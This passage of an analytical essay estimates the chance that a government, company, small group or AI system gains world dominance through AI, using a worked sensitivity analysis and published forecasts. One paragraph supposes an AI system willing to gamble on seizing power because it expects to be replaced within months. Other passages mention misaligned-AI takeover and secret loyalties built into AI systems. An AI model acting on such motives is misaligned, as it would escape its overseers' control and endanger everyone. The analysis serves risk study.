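An autocratic ruler has fewer people to persuade, so the choice depends more on the ruler's own aims. According to the report, Hitler would most likely have used a nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, but it leaves open what Stalin would have done. Autocracies can also be cautious, since a ruler who loses a war may lose power or be killed. Writing in early 2025, Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it would seek a decisive advantage through AI. His evidence suggested that the party was mostly interested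 in specific applications.

A company would probably choose between selling its technology and withholding it long before it could attack anyone. Investors usually favor sales. As a summary of *Superintelligence* notes, governments have a strong security incentive to nationalize a project that might produce superintelligence. The company therefore might not make the final decision.

**A small group that has seized power** would face fewer of these restraints. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. The paper describes three dangers. Heads of state or company executives could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into the systems, or a few people could keep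 the most powerful systems for their own use.

All three would weaken the need for internal cooperation, which Bostrom lists as a reason for restraint. The members of such a group would also have shown that they were willing to take power illegitimately. They might still be content to rule one country, or too busy keeping control of it to attack others. But they would find it easier than most governments to block exports, which Davidson's route requires.

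The people who start an AI race may not control its result. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of an American national project. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* adds that, once AI does most of the work, a project could limit knowledge of its plans for dominance to very few people. An elected government might therefore win the race but lose control of the project before anyone had to decide whether to dominate.

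**An AI system** could have goals that make it far more willing to gamble than any of these human actors. Its advantage might also be unusually short-lived, because its developers may plan to replace it with a newer model. If it expected to be replaced within months, it would gain little by waiting.

### What governments and companies say they want

Official statements rarely mention ruling the world. Mateusz observes that supporters of an American race for AI usually avoid Bostrom's term. In 2024, Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, and Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage". That year, a US congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. A critic pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence that China was trying to gain a decisive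 advantage this way.

In January 2025, an executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". "Dominance" is ambiguous here, because the administration has pursued it largely by promoting exports.

Some companies have renounced certain uses of power. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. If training made a model follow this reliably, it could replace some of the restraint that human staff now provide. But companies and governments give up little by making such promises before they have an advantage, and can revise them afterward, so the promises are weak evidence of how they would use it.

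### Putting a probability on the choice

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* guesses that the leading project has a two-thirds chance of attempting a unipolar outcome, and that three-quarters of such attempts would end in an existential catastrophe, most often an AI takeover. That leaves about a 17% chance overall of a unipolar outcome under human control.

The two-thirds figure can't be the last factor in the chain, because it isn't restricted to projects that have gained a decisive advantage. Projects that seek dominance are more likely to keep secrets, invest in weapons and withhold technology, so they are more likely to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose half of all leading projects want to dominate, and that 20% of these gain a decisive advantage, compared with 5% of the others. Then 80% of the projects that gain one would want to dominate.

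Some leaders may gain the ability to dominate without wanting it. In one of the essay's scenarios, a government with a decisive advantage uses its superintelligence to give everyone a roughly equal say in the future. A leader is more likely to do this if it entered the race mainly to stop someone else from winning. The United States began building the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany had already surrendered by the time the United States had its monopoly.

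## Which term carries the most uncertainty

Writers on AI dominance disagree about which term decides the outcome. Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of takeoff. Hanson and Christiano emphasize how widely projects share ideas, while Kokotajlo's corrected argument depends on how much of its progress the leader discovers and keeps to itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare attack time with lag plus defense time. Davidson's route to dominance depends on preventing copying. In Sytsma's simulations, the outcome depends on whether a technology gap widens itself, and in Pimpale's scenario it depends on how long it takes to disarm a nuclear power. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* takes the simplest position, that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, which should make those outcomes easier to predict.

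A term can look decisive partly because its author gave it a wide range. Sytsma, for example, gave feedback a wide range, which made feedback likely to matter more than the head start. A fair ranking has to give each term a range that reflects what people know about it.

### Measuring a term's contribution

A term adds uncertainty to a forecast only if the result depends on it and its value is poorly known. The distance from Washington to Beijing matters a great deal to a missile attack, but it is well known, so it adds no uncertainty.

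The usual measure of how much uncertainty a term carries is its share of the variance in the result. A forecaster draws a random value for every term, calculates the result, repeats this many times and measures how much the results vary. The share due to a term *alone* is the part of that variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the term's true value.

Terms also interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, a faster takeoff may help an actor with a six-month lead but does nothing for one with no lead. A term's share *including interactions* is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the true value of every other term. Sarma and colleagues recommend transparent sensitivity analyses for the models that shape expectations about AI, and calculating these shares is one way to do them.

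### An illustration with assumed inputs

Suppose that dominance is feasible if

time lead × speed multiplier × fraction retained > required lead

The left side is the lead that survives takeoff, measured in years of progress at the pre-takeoff pace. The required lead, measured in the same unit, is large if capability is hard to convert into control or if rivals can respond quickly.

Let each input follow a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed, and let the four be independent.

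| Input | Median | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Range covering 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lead | 4 months | 0.7 | 1.3 to 13 months |
| Speed multiplier | 5 | 1.0 | 1 to 26 |
| Fraction retained | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.16 to 1.6 |
| Required lead | 10 years | 1.5 | 10 months to 118 years |

These values are assumptions chosen to show the method, not estimates. The time lead is between the central estimates for a leading company and for the United States, and the multiplier is within the working range of 3 to 10. There is much less evidence for the required lead and the fraction retained. The required lead has the widest range because a cyberattack might need only a small advantage, while disarming a nuclear power might need an enormous one. The fraction retained is above 1 in about one case in six, meaning the leader's lead grows during takeoff.

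With every input at its median, the leader ends up with 4 months × 5 × 0.5 = 10 months of progress. It needs ten years, so it has only a twelfth of the required lead. To find how often it has enough, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

average log margin = ln(1/12) ≈ −2.48

standard deviation = √(0.7² + 1.0² + 0.7² + 1.5²) = √4.23 ≈ 2.06

Dominance is feasible when the log margin is above zero. Zero is about 1.21 standard deviations above the margin's average, so the probability that dominance is feasible is about 11%.

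| Input | Share of variance in the log margin | Share of variance in the yes-or-no result, alone | Share in the yes-or-no result, including interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lead | 12% | 5% | 37% |
| Speed multiplier | 24% | 10% | 52% |
| Fraction retained | 12% | 5% | 37% |
| Required lead | 53% | 28% | 76% |

The log margin has no interactions, because it is a sum, so its shares add up to 100% apart from rounding. The yes-or-no result is different. The four terms alone account for less than half of its variance, and the rest comes from interactions. (The last column adds up to more than 100% because it counts each interaction once for every term involved.)

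The required lead contributes the most uncertainty by every measure. Knowing the other three inputs exactly would still leave, on average, about three quarters of the original variance.

The required lead ranks first only because its value is the most uncertain. Doubling any one of the time lead, the multiplier or the fraction retained would raise the probability from 11% to 19%, as would halving the required lead. Replacing the four-month time lead with seven and a half months, about the American lead over China, raises the probability to 18%, and nobody thinks the true time lead is ten years. But the required lead could plausibly be two years or fifty.

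| Required lead, if known | Probability with a median multiplier of 5 | Probability with a median multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 27% | 84% |
| 10 years | 4% | 45% |
| 50 years | 0.2% | 10% |

The table also shows that the effect of speed depends on how much progress the leader needs. A tenfold increase in speed adds 57 percentage points if the leader needs two years of progress, but only about 10 if it needs fifty.

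In the middle row, fixing the required lead at its median lowers the probability from 11% to 4%, although the typical case hasn't changed. Most of the 11% came from the chance that dominance needs far less than ten years of progress. A forecaster who uses a single best guess for each term will therefore understate the probability whenever success depends on an unusually favorable value.

### Testing speed

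The same example can show whether takeoff speed matters by itself. The cases below raise the median multiplier from 5 to 50, keep its spread the same, and then change one other input.

| Case | Probability that dominance is feasible |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 11% |
| Multiplier of 50 | 46% |
| Multiplier of 50, median time lead cut to 12 days | 11% |
| Multiplier of 50, median fraction retained raised to 0.8 | 56% |
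| Any multiplier, no time lead | 0% |

Takeoff speed has a very large effect if the time lead stays the same. But if the follower also moves ten times faster, a four-month lead shrinks to 12 days and the effect disappears, a correction Kokotajlo made to his own argument. If a faster takeoff instead gives secrets less time to leak, speed helps the leader more than it would with a fixed time lead.

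The required lead can also change with speed. Suppose the obstacle is that factories and military training take a year, however fast the research goes. At a multiplier of 5, the leader must stay ahead for five years' worth of progress, and at 50 for fifty years' worth. The multiplier then appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

time lead × fraction retained > one year

The median leader is two months ahead, which is too little to dominate at any takeoff speed. The effect of takeoff speed depends on how much of the lead required for dominance is a technological advantage and how much is calendar time.

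The multiplier's 24% share of variance is based on the assumption that speed is unrelated to the other inputs, so a forecaster can't use it to determine the effect of speed.

### How the inputs and the grouping change the ranking

Suppose a forecaster is more confident about the required lead and gives its logarithm a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the required lead falls between about 4 and 23 years in 90% of cases. The speed multiplier would then account for 45% of the variance in the log margin and the required lead for only 11%. The probability of feasible dominance would fall to about 5%. Such confidence might be reasonable for one actor using one method, since much of the original spread comes from averaging over very different routes to power.

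The ranking depends on how the terms are grouped, even if nobody's beliefs change. The required lead combines two of the report's six terms, rivals' responses and conversion. If it were the product of two independent factors with equal spreads, each would account for about 27% of the variance, slightly more than the multiplier's 24%. With three such factors, each would account for 18%, and the multiplier would rank first. A forecaster could also combine the time lead, the multiplier and the fraction retained into a single "surviving lead", which would account for 47%.

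Saying that one term matters most is therefore misleading unless the other terms are also listed. With these inputs, it is safer to say that slightly more than half of the uncertainty is about how large an advantage is enough to dominate, and the rest is about how large the advantage will be.

The illustration has so far covered only whether dominance is feasible. The probability of a unipolar outcome is the chance that dominance is feasible multiplied by the chance that a leader with the advantage uses it successfully. If that second chance is 50%, the result is about 6%. If it is anywhere from 20% to 90%, the result is between 2% and 10%. This range is wide, but much narrower than the one produced by moving the required lead from 50 years to 2.

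If the leader had a 90% chance of being able to dominate, its intentions would become the main question, because the same range for the choice would put the probability of domination anywhere from 18% to 81%. A forecaster who accepts Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of months could be decisive should therefore spend more time on who would hold the lead than on whether it would be enough.

### Errors in multiplying stages

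It is hard to judge a late stage while assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. In the illustration, dominance is feasible in 11% of cases, and those cases look quite different from the median case.

| Input | Median in all cases | Typical value where dominance is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Time lead | 4 months | 6 months |
| Speed multiplier | 5 | 11 |
| Fraction retained | 0.5 | 0.75 |
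| Required lead | 10 years | 1.6 years |

(The typical values are geometric means, a form of average suited to quantities that multiply.)

The last stage, the choice to dominate, concerns only the leaders in the right-hand column. They usually have somewhat longer leads than normal, but the main difference is that dominance turned out to require far less than expected. This suggests that they have a relatively easy method, perhaps hacking, and they may be more willing to use it than a government would be to prepare a nuclear strike. Anyone who estimates the probability of this choice by picturing an ordinary leader facing ordinary obstacles will probably set it too low.

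Dependence among the inputs also changes the result. If fast takeoffs tend to go with better retention (a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms), the probability rises from 11% to 13%. If fast takeoffs tend to go with shorter time leads (a correlation of −0.5), it falls to 9%. In the extreme case where a single cause moves all four inputs together, for or against the leader, the probability is 26%. Dependence also makes the variance shares harder to interpret, because related inputs share some of the variance.

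Another error comes from dividing the event into too many stages. Six stages at 70% each give a combined probability of about 12%, while twelve at 70% give 1.4%. Splitting each stage in two shouldn't make the event less likely, so each half would need a probability of about 84%. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so a long chain of estimates can make even a likely event look very unlikely.

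A chain can also give too low a figure because it covers only one route to the outcome. The illustration leaves out an actor that overtakes midway. It also leaves out a country that outgrows the others without attacking them, for which the required lead would be a different quantity. If the main route has an 11% chance and two other routes have 5% each, the total is about 20% if they are independent, but closer to 11% if all three depend on the same fast takeoff.

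How much an omitted route matters depends on the forecaster's other beliefs. The hardware moat and the development flywheel caused only 4% of the 100-fold income gaps that Sytsma simulated. But if a forecaster thinks a self-feeding technology gap is very unlikely, these two routes would account for most of the remaining risk.

### Published probabilities

Few people have published a probability for dominance through AI, and their figures concern different events. The fullest set comes from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, which gives 17% to a unipolar outcome, 25% to a multipolar one and 58% to an existential catastrophe. In a unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the course of the future. All three figures assume that someone eventually builds superintelligence, which the author thinks is about 50% likely by the end of 2031.

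The 17% leaves out some cases of dominance. The author counts a world takeover by a misaligned AI as a catastrophe, even if a single system ends up in control. A government that gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up counts as multipolar. Excluding catastrophes, the unipolar outcome has 40% of the remaining probability.

The same calculation has no term for an attempt at dominance that fails without causing a catastrophe. One of the essay's scenarios describes such a failure, in which other nuclear powers discover a secret project and force it to become multinational. If half of the attempts that avoid catastrophe ended this way, the unipolar figure would fall to 8% and the multipolar one would rise to 33%. In discussion with readers, the author said that a nation could gain a decisive advantage if it had a large secret lead and had solved how to align superintelligence, but called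 that combination unlikely. The arithmetic behind the 17% therefore leaves out almost all of the question of feasibility, which dominates the uncertainty in the illustration.

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) asks about a singleton "as opposed to a multipolar world". In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave it 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%. By November, with 59 forecasters, the estimate had dropped to 33%. The drop is hard to interpret with so few participants, and the earlier range already included both figures. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could also arise by treaty, so the estimate may overstate the chance that one actor overpowers the rest.

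The estimates for companies are much lower. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024), which is about dominating the world economy, 58 forecasters gave a 3% chance in mid-2025, with a range of 1% to 14%. The figure was 6% by November. Forecasters also gave a 6% chance in a question by will_aldred (2024) on whether an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI. Both questions would resolve as "no" even if a company came to dominate in the tenth year after AGI.

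On another question by will_aldred, which concerns conversion more directly, forecasters gave a 30% chance that nuclear deterrence will no longer hold five years after AGI. Deterrence could fail without anyone gaining control of the world, for instance if several countries became able to disarm each other. Still, a 30% chance of failure makes it hard to be very confident that nuclear weapons will restrain the leading actor.

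A play-money market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, stood at 64%. It resolves yes if one superintelligence exists alone for long enough to become more powerful than any single government. Such an AI could still be weaker than several governments acting together. The market had only 18 traders, and its creator will judge the result, so the 64% is weak evidence even for the event they were betting on.

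In Christiano's *AMA*, an online question session in 2021, a reader asked about ways humanity might pass a point of no return before AI noticeably speeds up economic growth. Christiano gave "perhaps 5%" to a scenario in which powerful technologies exist but their owners deploy them too narrowly to accelerate growth in world output. This figure isn't a probability of dominance. He found the scenario hard to imagine because a country that held back its technology would need a very large lead to outcompete one that used it throughout its economy. He warned that all his probabilities in that answer were unreliable and made up on the spot.

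Another participant, Donald Hobson, replied that narrow deployment might not require an enormous lead. The owner of a technology may capture little of the wealth it creates, or extra money may buy little extra progress, for instance because the best researchers are too committed to their own projects to leave and chip owners refuse to sell. If deploying a technology also reveals how it works, deployment is worthwhile only if deploying one unit of research earns enough to pay for more than one new unit. This suggests that the fraction retained and the speed multiplier are linked, since a project that deploys less may keep more of its lead but progress more slowly.

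Christiano also puts the probability of a fast takeoff, judged by the growth of world output, at about 25%. Anyone who accepts that number can use it to check their own forecast. If they think dominance has a 40% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise, their overall probability must be 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%. If their direct estimate is 5%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and they should reconsider all four instead of changing only the direct estimate.

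Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of at least 30% is the closest published counterpart to the 11% in the illustration, since both concern the ability to dominate, not whether an actor uses it. He later withdrew his main argument for the estimate.

Differences in wording can change AI forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labor only by 2116. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently could shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Questions about dominance leave at least as much room for interpretation, so the gap between 3% for a company and 64% for a superintelligence may be a poor measure of how much the forecasters disagree.
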